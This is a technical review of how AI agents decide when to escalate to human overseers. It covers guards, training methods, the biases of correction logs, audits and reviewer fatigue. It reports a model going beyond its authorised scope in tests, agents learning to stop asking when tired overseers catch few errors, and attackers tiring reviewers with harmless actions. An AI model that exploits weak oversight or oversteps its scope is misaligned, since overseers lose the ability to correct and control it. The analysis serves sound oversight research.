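The choice of when to hand over is an *optimal-stopping* problem. At each step, the junior can escalate, which ends its part in the task, or pay for another step and get more evidence. The lowest expected cost from step *t* onwards is

*V*(*t*, *b*) = min[ *c* + (1 − *q*) × *L*, *k* + average of *V*(*t* + 1, *b*′) ]

Here *q* is the probability that the senior answers correctly, *k* is the penalty for one more step, and *b*′ is the updated estimate after that step. The average is over the possible next signals. At the last step the junior can't wait any longer, so the second option becomes (1 − *b*) × *L*, the expected loss from giving the junior's answer. A program can work backwards from there to find a threshold for each step, and the junior escalates when *b* falls below it. The proof that thresholds are optimal assumes that the signals are independent given the outcome,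 which isn't true of real text.

In a 40-step simulation, the penalty was 1 for an error, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each step, and the senior was right 90% of the time. Under optimal stopping, the agent escalated at the last step if its estimated chance of being right was below 75%. At earlier steps the threshold was only 2% to 8%, because another step added little penalty and might settle the question. A simpler rule compared escalating now with finishing alone and ignored the value of further evidence. Its threshold at the first step was 83%, well above the starting estimate of 60%, so it escalated 62% of tasks almost immediately. It got 93.4% of answers right, compared with 96.0% for optimal stopping, and used more computation.

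The model penalizes errors only in the final answer. An agent that makes tool calls can do harm much earlier, so it would have to end its wait for evidence before making any call it couldn't undo.

### Whether calibration matters more than the decision rule

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* mainly argues that better calibration of *b* helps more than a cleverer decision rule. The argument rests partly on a theorem about the choice between escalating now and finishing alone. If the junior uses the threshold at which the two options have equal loss, bad estimates add a loss of at most *L* times their average error. With *L* = 10 and estimates that are off by 5 percentage points on average, the added loss is at most 0.5 per task.

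The simulation results are consistent with this. When 30% of the junior's wrong answers produced the same signals as right ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the junior needed help just as often. By contrast, replacing the full set of thresholds with a well-chosen constant threshold reduced accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.8%.

A bad rule can still do damage, as the 93.4% for the simpler rule shows, and the theorem's limit is higher for a badly placed threshold. Besides changing calibration, the test with misleading signals made some wrong answers look exactly like right ones, so even a perfectly calibrated program couldn't have told them apart.

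Calibration alone isn't enough. In the 1,000-task example, an agent that gives every task a 5.6% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but never asks. The paper recommends judging estimates by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and the score reflects both calibration and how well the estimates tell cases apart. The agent that treats all tasks alike scores 0.053, and one that knows the error rates of routine and unusual tasks scores 0.048.

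A test with real models used 257 short programming tasks, a junior model with 1.5 billion parameters and a senior model with 7 billion. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the senior 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 50%, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together they generated slightly less text than the junior alone. Deciding only after the junior had finished gave about the same accuracy as handing over partway, but the pair then generated 41% more text than the junior alone. These figures weight both models' text equally, even though the senior is almost five times as large.

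Early handovers also relied on weak evidence. Given one task the junior would solve and one it wouldn't, the estimate ranked them correctly 51% of the time at the start of the answer, about the same as guessing, and 76% of the time at the end. The senior failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior got wrong, so even with perfect escalation the pair would have solved only 83.3% of all tasks. The test covered a single pair of models and used a constant threshold, so it did not evaluate the full stopping rule.

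*Knowing When to Ask for Help* advises against training a model to choose directly between escalating and continuing. If the estimate is separate from this choice, developers can adjust to changes in the downsides of either option by setting new thresholds, without retraining the model, and people can monitor the estimate as the agent works.

### A guard that executes, asks or refuses

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) train a model to decide when to escalate, though they keep an adjustable threshold. The model, a guard with 4 billion parameters, checks each tool call before it runs. It receives the user's request, the steps so far, the proposed call and any notes about the user's preferences, and it chooses to execute, ask or refuse. Refusal is for actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as leaking internal data. The guard is meant to ask only when the user's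 answer matters, so that people don't approve prompts by reflex.

The data consist of 9,203 proposed tool calls. About half come from an agent working in real office software filled with invented data, and the rest from five public benchmarks. Two language models labelled every call using a written list of 14 triggers, so none of the labels come from real corrections. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, and they reported 92% human agreement. The triggers for asking include a payment with no amount, two files with the same name, and an irreversible action with a large effect. The guard therefore learns to apply a written policy to individual cases rather than to predict what a particular overseer would have stopped.

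Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which makes the target reasoning, decision and explanation more probable for each call. Afterwards, the operator can make the guard more or less cautious without retraining it. If refusing is the most probable decision, the guard refuses. Otherwise it executes the call only if

*P*(execute) / [*P*(execute) + *P*(ask)] ≥ threshold.

For example, if the guard assigns probabilities of 60% to executing, 30% to asking and 10% to refusing, the ratio is about 0.67. The guard asks at the threshold of 0.68 that Chen and colleagues used for their main results, but would execute at a threshold of 0.65.

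In the table, needless deferrals are the share of calls labelled "execute" on which the model asked. Missed deferrals are the share of calls labelled "ask" that the model executed.

| Model | Accuracy | Needless deferrals | Missed deferrals | Harmful calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B (the guard before training) | 52.0% | 23.0% | 47.0% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 52.0% |
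| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 82.1% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 92.7% |

The guard assessed real tool calls along with the results of earlier ones, whereas the language models in the Oversight Game were tested without tool use. But the comparison favours Safety Sentry, because only it was trained on labels based on the 14 triggers. Part of its lead may come from training on this particular policy rather than from a better ability to assess risk.

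A more informative test used an email service that was not in the training data. Safety Sentry was right on 85.4% of the 198 calls and Claude Opus 4.7 on 80.8%, a difference of nine calls. Safety Sentry's rate of needless deferrals rose to 16.5% and its rate of missed deferrals to 7.7%.

The guard, Safety Sentry, was much better than the other models at using notes about the user. The same call can need different decisions for different users, since one may want to confirm every irreversible change while another has already approved a routine one. Chen and colleagues tested pairs of cases in which adding a note changed the right answer. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it, while Safety Sentry's went from 88.4% to 87.0%. When the researchers retrained the guard without the 1,535 examples that had notes, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 74.3% on cases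 with notes but changed little on other cases.

These notes stated the relevant preference explicitly, but real records of what a user wants are often less clear. In a separate test of 100 cases, contradictory or outdated notes reduced the guard's accuracy from 87% to 81% and raised its missed deferrals from 5.7% to 12%.

### Rewarding the agent for a whole task

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train the agent itself, whereas a guard leaves the agent unchanged. The reward was based on checklists rather than corrections. For each training task, GPT-5.1 wrote yes-or-no criteria about the tools the agent used, the inputs it gave them, its reply to the user and its helpfulness. The reward was a weighted average of the four scores. The agent attempted each task eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

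Training Qwen3-8B with RUBAS reduced its average risk score on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Training the model to imitate safe examples reduced the risk score only to 39.1%. In one case, a user asked the agent to clear unnecessary files. Most of the models trained in other ways deleted files, but the RUBAS agent asked for confirmation.

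That case is encouraging, but the benchmarks don't measure how often the agent asks needlessly or fails to ask. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 were harmful requests and only 235 were sensitive ones with ambiguous risks, so most of the training was about what not to do. Low risk scores can also be misleading, because an agent that can barely use tools makes few dangerous tool calls. One version of Qwen3-14B, trained on pairs of better and worse attempts, had an average risk score of 11.8%, lower than the RUBAS version's 24.8%, but training had broken it and it scored 0.2% on ordinary tool use.

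### Whether trained caution lasts

Developers often continue training a model after teaching it to be cautious, and the later training may undo the caution. In chat models, even training on harmless data can weaken earlier safety training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether this also happens in agents that use tools.

Plaut used the 144 ToolEmu tasks that Overman and Bayati built their scenarios from, but had agents carry them out with simulated tools. Plaut collected attempts by 27 models and used two language models, at least one of them also among the 27, to score each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on pairs of attempts at the same task, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the higher-scoring attempt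 in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing.

Before this training, the models tended to act at the first opportunity. In one task, a user asked for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but didn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and changed the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

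Plaut then trained the safety-trained models for helpfulness and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = [safety(both) − safety(helpfulness only)] / [safety(safety only) − safety(helpfulness only)]

"Both" means safety training followed by helpfulness training. For example, if safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a score of 2.34 after both would be a persistence of 84%. Plaut found an average persistence of 84% at each of two training strengths. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, with wide margins of error.

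The 84% figure doesn't measure how many of the extra questions survived, because the safety score also rewards refusing a task or finding a safe way to do it. The helpfulness training may also have been too weak to undo much. When safety training came second, only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived, which fits that explanation. Both rounds of training used the same set of tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether caution would survive training on different tasks, such as programming. Plaut tested only one training method and one benchmark, and none of the four models was close to the state of the art.

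With every training method, safer models were generally less helpful. Even training for both at once didn't produce a model that was good at both, although the training data included attempts that were both safe and helpful. The scoring may cause part of this trade-off. An agent that identifies what is missing and offers the user clear options typically gets 3 for safety but only 2 for helpfulness. To get 3 for both, it usually has to find the missing information with its tools and finish the task. That is the better choice when the information is available, but the agent could not have used any tool to find out what dose the user had in mind.

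OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope and went ahead without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks but still fell short of OpenAI's standard for staying within scope.

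## What the record of corrections leaves out

Much of the language-model training described above took its labels from cost formulas, checklists or the judgments of other models. A company that wants to learn from its own staff instead works from a log of the agent's actions, the corrections that followed some of them, and the questions the agent asked. The log is hard to learn from because an uncorrected action may still be wrong, and because the log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent hadn't asked a question.

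### What an uncorrected action can mean

The intervention reward is 0 whenever no correction follows an action. The action may have been right, the overseer may have missed an error, or the harm may come later. If an agent books a family's trip for the wrong weekend and they find out at the airport, the booking will have counted as a success in training for weeks.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people who reviewed a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. *Looks Fine to Me* measured how often people missed defects when they had an agent write short Python functions. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed it in 28 of 71 cases (39%), with rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they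 rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking overseers how sure they are would not identify which entries in the record to distrust.

These were short laboratory tasks, so 39% is not a general catch rate. Automatic checks can miss errors too. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that a program checking a robot's grasp can miss faults its sensors don't detect, and that training can then reinforce the faulty grasp.

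### A catch rate of 40%

The example of 1,000 tasks can illustrate the damage. The agent errs on 2% of 800 routine tasks and 20% of 200 unusual ones. Each error carries a penalty of 10, and each question a penalty of 1. Suppose the overseer catches 40% of the errors, but always too late to prevent the harm, so every error still carries the full penalty.

In the log, an error carries a penalty only if a correction follows. Acting alone with a chance of error *p* therefore brings an average penalty of *p* × 0.4 × 10, or 4*p*, although the true average loss is 10*p*. A policy trained on the log asks when 4*p* exceeds 1, which means when *p* exceeds 25%. More generally, with a catch rate *k*,

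learned threshold = *c* / (*k* × *L*).

The right threshold is 10%. The unusual tasks, at 20%, lie between the two thresholds, so the policy stops asking about them.

| Policy | Questions | Errors | Errors caught | Cost in the log | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: ask on unusual tasks | 200 | 16 | 6.4 | 264 | 360 |
| Learned: never ask | 0 | 56 | 22.4 | 224 | 560 |

The numbers are invented for illustration, but the mechanism is general and does not require the agent to hide anything. A developer who compared the two policies by their logs would see a 15% improvement, although the true loss had risen by 56%. A longer log would not help, because the average penalty it recorded for acting alone on unusual tasks would settle at 0.8 instead of the true value of 2.

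The result also doesn't depend on corrections coming too late. If every correction prevented the harm completely, the true costs would be 296 for the correct policy and 336 for never asking. Penalties based on the log would then fall on exactly the errors that did no harm, because the harmful errors would be missing from it.

In this example, the policy keeps asking about unusual tasks only if the catch rate is above 50%. In *Looks Fine to Me*, self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the planted defects, and self-described intermediate programmers fixed 39%. The agent would therefore learn to ask if it were trained on the advanced group's corrections, but not if it were trained on the intermediate group's. The 57% is a rough figure because there were only seven advanced programmers.

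A designer who knew the catch rate could compensate by raising the penalty for a correction from 10 to 10 / 0.4 = 25, which brings the threshold back to 10%. But one penalty can't suit tasks with different catch rates. At a catch rate of 75%, the threshold would be about 5%, and the agent would ask too often. At 8%, the threshold would be 50%. With the original penalty of 10, it would be 125%, so the agent would not ask even if it was certain to be wrong. The designer has to measure the catch rate separately for each kind of task, and keep measuring it, because it changes as overseers tire or learn.

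### What a question hides

If the agent asks the overseer before acting and the overseer changes the action, nobody finds out what the original action would have caused.

Statisticians call this the *selective-labels problem*, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. The standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of lending, where a bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, and hiring, where an employer sees performance only from the people it hires.

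The available outcomes come from cases that someone already considered safe enough. A program trained on them estimates *P*(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), in the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), but the designer wants *P*(*Y* | *X*). *Y* is the outcome, *X* is the recorded information about the case, and *D* = 1 means that the human made the decision that reveals the outcome.

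Suppose the agent asks about all 200 unusual tasks, and the overseer approves the 160 correct proposals and changes the 40 wrong ones. All 160 approved actions turn out well. A program trained only on the outcomes of approved actions would estimate the agent's error rate on unusual tasks as zero, which would suggest that the agent could stop asking.

The designer can avoid this by counting each change as an error, which gives the right figure of 20%. But that count measures the overseer's opinion. An overseer who approves by reflex makes the agent look safe, and one who likes to rewrite things makes it look dangerous. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous for the same reason.

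The Q-learning version described earlier doesn't use the answers, so if it stops exploring, it can't discover that a question is no longer needed. Suppose an update cuts the task policy's error rate on unusual tasks from 20% to 5%. The deference policy will keep asking 200 questions per 1,000 tasks, for a total penalty of 200, when the penalty for acting alone would be 100.

### Learning from decisions people have already made

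Some methods try to learn a deference policy from records that contain the outcome of only the chosen action. Researchers call such records *bandit feedback*, after a gambler who learns what one slot machine pays but not what the others would have paid. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) use a log of past human decisions and their rewards to train an algorithm that makes the same kind of decision and a *router* that sends each new case to the algorithm or to a person.

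The log shows how well people did, but the researchers must estimate how well the algorithm would have done. They count only the cases in which the algorithm might have made the recorded choice, and weight each by

*π*(*a* | *x*) / *π*₀(*a* | *x*).

The numerator is the probability that the algorithm would take action *a* in case *x*, and the denominator is the probability that the people did. If people gave a refund in 25% of similar complaints, and the algorithm always would, each recorded refund counts four times. It stands in for the complaints where people chose something else. Training maximises the sum, over all recorded cases, of

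*d* × (*r* − *C*) + (1 − *d*) × *r* × *π*(*a* | *x*) / *π*₀(*a* | *x*),

where *d* is the router's probability of choosing a person, *r* is the recorded reward and *C* is the cost of the person's time.

To check the results, the researchers needed to know what the other choices would have earned, so they took data with known right answers and hid the reward for every choice except the one made. In one test, five people had labelled passages from biomedical papers, and a correct label earned 1. The table gives total rewards out of a possible 300. In the "separate" version, the researchers trained the router after the algorithm, and in the "joint" version they trained both together.

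| Cost of a human decision | People alone | Algorithm alone | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 231 | 232 | 250 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 231 | 231 | 238 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 231 | 231 | 240 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 231 | 231 | 230 |

Joint training helped most when people and the algorithm offered about equal value. In that case, the separate router added almost nothing, which is discouraging for a company that wants to add a deference policy to an agent it can't retrain. But on another set of real human labels, the separate router earned 77, close to the joint version's 79 and well above the algorithm's 67 and the people's 54.

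### When nobody ever tried the alternative

The weights work only if people sometimes took each action in each kind of case. If they never took an action in some kind of case, *π*₀ is 0 there, and no recorded case can substitute for the missing ones. Similarly, if an agent always asks about a kind of task, its log has no cases where it did that kind of task without asking.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 10,000 test cases, where a good decision scored 0.5 and a bad one −0.5. They varied the share of cases in which people always made the same correct choice.

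| Share of cases with only one choice on record | People alone | Joint system | Joint system with gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1,774 | 1 | 424 |
| 20% | −994 | 131 | 1,723 |
| 30% | −243 | −811 | 2,117 |
| 40% | 496 | −613 | 2,752 |
| 50% | 1,239 | −1,008 | 2,417 |

As people made more good decisions, the system that learned from them got worse. In the last row, the system would have earned over 2,000 more by leaving every case to people. The cause is similar to the problem with uncaught errors. An action that nobody took adds 0 to the estimate, although it would have earned −0.5, so the estimate overstates how well the algorithm does. Increasing the training data from 300 to 2,000 decisions did not steadily improve the results.

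The last column shows a repair that the 2018 paper on expert consistency also proposed. If people never chose an action in some kind of case, the program assumes that the action would have turned out badly there. This assumption worked well in a set of 10,000 images labelled by many people. Where the people's choice was almost perfectly predictable, they earned 0.9995 out of 1 on average, and where it was least predictable, they earned 0.24. The repair is weaker when people are consistently wrong. In the simulation's 20% row, the reward fell from 1,723 to 608 when half of the consistent choices were mistakes.

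For a deference policy, this assumption decides in advance whether the agent should defer, which is what the designer wants to find out. If staff have always handled refunds above $500 themselves, the program will treat the agent as bad at them and keep sending them to staff, however good the agent becomes.

The weights also require the log to contain everything that influenced both the human's choice and the outcome. If a manager takes over a supplier's orders after a worrying phone call, the log doesn't record the call. Gao and Yin (2025), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, developed a version that allows for such hidden factors. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when there are hidden factors, the data may only narrow a policy's performance to a range. Getting a single figure requires further assumptions, including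 that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

### Random audits

A company can collect the data missing from its record of corrections by reviewing a random sample of the actions its agent took without asking. Suppose the agent never asks and makes 40 errors on 200 unusual tasks. A reviewer who checks each action with a probability of 10%, and finds every error in the actions checked, will check about 20 of these tasks and find about four errors. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of about 40 errors, which matches the true number.

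Reviewing risky tasks more often makes sense, but each reviewed case must then have a weight of 1 divided by its chance of review.

| Tasks | Chance of review | Reviews | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine | 5% | 40 | 0.8 | 20 | 16 |
| 200 unusual | 50% | 100 | 20 | 2 | 40 |

The weighted total is 56 errors in 1,000 tasks, which matches the true rate of 5.6%. Without weights, the reviewer would report 20.8 errors in 140 reviews, or 15%. A designer who applied that 15% rate to all tasks would make the agent ask about everything, because the rate is above the 10% threshold.

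If a review costs as much as a question, these audits cost 140 per 1,000 tasks, less than the 200 that the correct policy saves. Thorough reviews may cost more, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Small samples are also noisy. With a uniform 10% chance of review, the reviewer would have about a one in five chance of finding two or fewer errors on unusual tasks, which is too few to show that asking is worthwhile. A 1% chance of review is worse, because each error found then counts as 100. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2021) limited this noise by capping the weights at 10. Under that cap, an error that should count as 100 would count as only 10, so the estimate would be steadier but too low.

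Weighting can't correct for errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch only 40% of the errors in unusual tasks, the estimate for those tasks is 16 errors instead of 40. A company can measure the share that reviewers miss by planting known errors, as *Looks Fine to Me* did.

The reviewer can also step in before the action takes effect, which amounts to making the agent ask at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé, 2020) uses this approach in a program that labels words in sentences. The program draws on a free but unreliable source of suggestions and an expert whose time is expensive. A classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with a suggestion, and the program normally consults the expert only if the classifier predicts disagreement. Without the random queries, the program would get no correction when the classifier wrongly predicts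 agreement.

Theorists call this situation *apple tasting*, because a person learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. The program therefore sometimes consults the expert even when it expects the expert to agree, with probability √((*m* + 1) / *t*), where *t* is the number of consultations so far and *m* is the number of wrong predictions they revealed. With 4 mistakes, the probability is 22% after 100 consultations and 7% after 1,000. Brantley and colleagues adjust the rule to consult more often about common suggestions. They report that the program needed far fewer expert labels without losing accuracy, though their expert was simulated.

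One-sided feedback can lead even the best possible learner to make more mistakes. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Apple Tasting* that, when a perfect rule exists, the expected number of mistakes over *T* cases can stay constant, grow like √*T* or grow like *T*. With full feedback, it can only stay constant or grow like *T*. For some problems, then, hiding one side of the feedback turns a constant number of mistakes into one that keeps growing, although the mistakes become rarer over time.

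### Acting without asking, and waiting

Audits can find missed errors, but not what would happen if the agent stopped asking about a kind of task. To find that out, the agent must sometimes act without asking when its policy is to ask. On unusual tasks with a 20% error rate, each trial adds an expected loss of 1. A few trials are weak evidence, because even if the error rate is still 20%, ten in a row will pass without an error 11% of the time. If 40% of errors are caught, ten in a row will pass without a correction 43% of the time, so a reviewer should check every trial.

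Differences between overseers can provide some of this evidence without deliberate trials. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that an outcome hidden under one decision-maker might have been observed under another. If one manager wants to be asked about every refund and another lets the agent handle those under $200, the second manager's cases under $200 show how the agent does alone. For a fair comparison, the company has to assign cases to managers more or less at random. The method can't help with cases that every manager insists on being asked about.

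When harm can appear late, the designer can set a waiting period for each kind of action and leave the reward blank until the period ends, instead of recording 0 on the first day. Gao and colleagues (2021) assume that rewards arrive immediately and leave delays to future work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and its errors come to light after two months. If it wrongly never asks, it will lose an extra 400 in reward before the first outcomes arrive. By then, developers may have updated the task policy, so the outcomes come from an agent no longer in use.

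When errors are irreversible, letting the agent act where it would normally ask is unacceptable. If an error causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, ten trials at a 20% error rate have an expected loss of 2,000, and the people who bear it may not be the ones who benefit from a better policy. Joshi and colleagues ruled out such trials on patients for this reason. Restoring an earlier version of the software can't repair a damaged object, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out. Waiting for outcomes and auditing past actions add no new harm, but they reveal an irreversible error only after it has happened. Random reviews of actions that could cause such errors have to take place before the actions go ahead.

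The agent can still learn from the questions it asks. It can record what it would have done, let the overseer decide without seeing this, and compare the two. Brantley and colleagues' program makes a similar comparison whenever it consults the expert. But agreement shows only that the overseer made the same choice, which may be wrong, and the agent needs a lot of agreement to justify acting alone when errors are much worse than questions. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a question, acting alone is better only if the error rate is below 0.1%. Even if the overseer is always right, the agent would need about 3,000 questions without a disagreement to establish with 95% confidence that its error rate is that low, and it might have to start the count again after an update to its task policy.

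## Overseers who tire, disagree and change

A company that audits its agent can estimate how many errors its reviewers catch, but the calculations so far have treated that catch rate as fixed for each kind of task. Overseers vary, and more data corrects for only some of that variation. A person may stop an action one day and let an identical one through the next, for no particular reason. Slips like these average out, which is why RLIF can learn from an overseer who is right 95% of the time. But if two managers have different standards, more data only gives a more precise average of the two, which may suit neither. Fatigue lowers the catch rate as questions pile up, so how often the agent asks affects how reliable its overseer is. Trust builds up over months, so a year's log mixes the judgments a user made when new and wary with those the same user made later.

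### The same person, a different moment

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, and for one, 13% differed by more than three seconds. The Res-HIL robot takes seven actions a second, so three seconds is about 20 actions, and a penalty on the last action before a takeover could land that far from the mistake. Errors partly average out when some marks are early and others late, but an overseer who always reacts a second late marks the wrong action every time.

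GAINS is a reinforcement learning method designed for such overseers. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the average total reward that follows an action, while GAINS estimates how likely each possible total is. Suppose a robot can push a box quickly or slowly. Pushing quickly earns 10 half the time and −1 the other half, when the overseer stops the robot. Pushing slowly always earns 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so a robot trained with ordinary Q-learning would push quickly.

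GAINS uses *pessimistic exploration* instead. It draws several actions from its policy, scores each by the average of its worst outcomes, and takes the one with the highest score. If it counts the worst half of outcomes, pushing quickly scores −1 and pushing slowly scores 4, so it pushes slowly. Zhang and colleagues used the worst 50% or 70%, depending on the task. With 90%, the robot took too many risks and learned less efficiently, and with 10% it improved slowly. The pessimism affects only which actions the robot tries, because the policy still trains on averages.

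The researchers tested GAINS on four simulated tasks: lifting a cube, opening a cabinet, pushing three boxes to their targets and straightening a rope. People decided when to step in, and trained programs controlled the movements. Success earned a reward of 10, and a safety violation or the action just before a takeover earned −1. RLIF received the same task rewards in this comparison, although it normally learns from takeovers alone.

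On the box task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time. Zhang and colleagues reported leads of 44% over RLIF and 67% over HIL-SERL, apparently in percentage points. On the cube and cabinet tasks, AWAC, a method that favours imitating the more successful recorded actions, did about as well as GAINS and learned faster than the other existing methods. When the researchers disturbed the robot during the simulated tasks, GAINS recovered in 80.3% of trials on average, 43 percentage points more than HIL-SERL. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes. RLIF did poorly with the plug, probably because the operator had a blocked view and took over late.

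These results don't show how much of the lead comes from coping with inconsistent people. Removing pessimistic exploration lowered success on the box task by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. But removing an adjustment that helps the program learn from large, rare rewards lowered success by 30.7%, and that adjustment has little to do with the overseer. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare a consistent overseer with an inconsistent one.

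The range of possible totals can be wide because the action is risky or because the overseer is erratic. Asking helps much less in the second case, so a wide range is not always a good reason for an agent to ask.

### How extra questions let errors through

Suppose the agent in the 1,000-task example asks before acting, and its reviewer catches 90% of errors in the first 200 questions of the day. After that, the reviewer is worn out and catches 10%. Routine and unusual tasks arrive in random order.

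| Agent asks about | Questions | Errors caught | Errors that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 56 |
| Unusual tasks | 200 | 36 | 20 |
| 200 tasks at random | 200 | 10 | 46 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 15 | 41 |

Asking about every task lets through twice as many errors as asking only about unusual ones, because most of the reviewer's careful reviews go to routine tasks. But it still lets through fewer errors than asking about 200 tasks at random. Extra questions therefore do harm when they use up attention that riskier tasks needed, not simply because they tire the reviewer. So an agent gains from asking less only if it can tell which tasks are riskier.

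Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the decline as gradual. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)],

where *ℓ* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

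Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. It asks a reviewer about any action that scores at or above a threshold. The penalty is 1 for a needless question, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval and 50 for letting through one that should have been blocked. If the reviewer never tires, the threshold with the lowest penalty makes the guard ask about almost every action.

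Turan fitted the guard to a reviewer who tires by simulating that reviewer at each threshold and choosing the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

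Even the best settings let many dangerous actions through, partly because the guard ranks these hard cases badly. Turan acknowledges that the fatigue is assumed rather than measured in people. The formula also leaves out recovery, so breaks have no effect. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), an earlier work that Turan builds on, instead simulates experts who need to warm up and who perform best after 2.5% to 10% of the workload.

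A study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides some evidence from people. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea that reviewers catch less over time, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. But even the early rate is far below Turan's starting point, a fresh reviewer who catches everything. At these rates, the bigger problem is how little people catch before they tire. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic used the study to promote its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

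Some bad approvals have little to do with fatigue. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. Even a rested reviewer could easily approve "python3 setup.py", for instance, because it looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file.

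An attacker can also tire a reviewer on purpose, by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that asks the reviewer to approve 88% of routine actions gives the attacker a 40% chance of approval after 50 harmless actions. If the guard asks for approval of only 26%, the chance stays at zero until about 100 harmless actions, but reaches roughly 80% after about 250. A higher threshold for asking therefore only makes the attack take longer.

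Fatigue distorts the training signal as well. When the catch rate falls to 10%, the threshold that an agent learns from logged corrections rises to 100%. If its state includes the time of day, the agent would learn to stop asking in the afternoon, when its tired overseer catches few errors. A company could plant known errors to test its reviewers, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests. Planting them at different times of day would let the company estimate a catch rate for each level of fatigue and adjust the penalties to match.

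### Trust in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude Code finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

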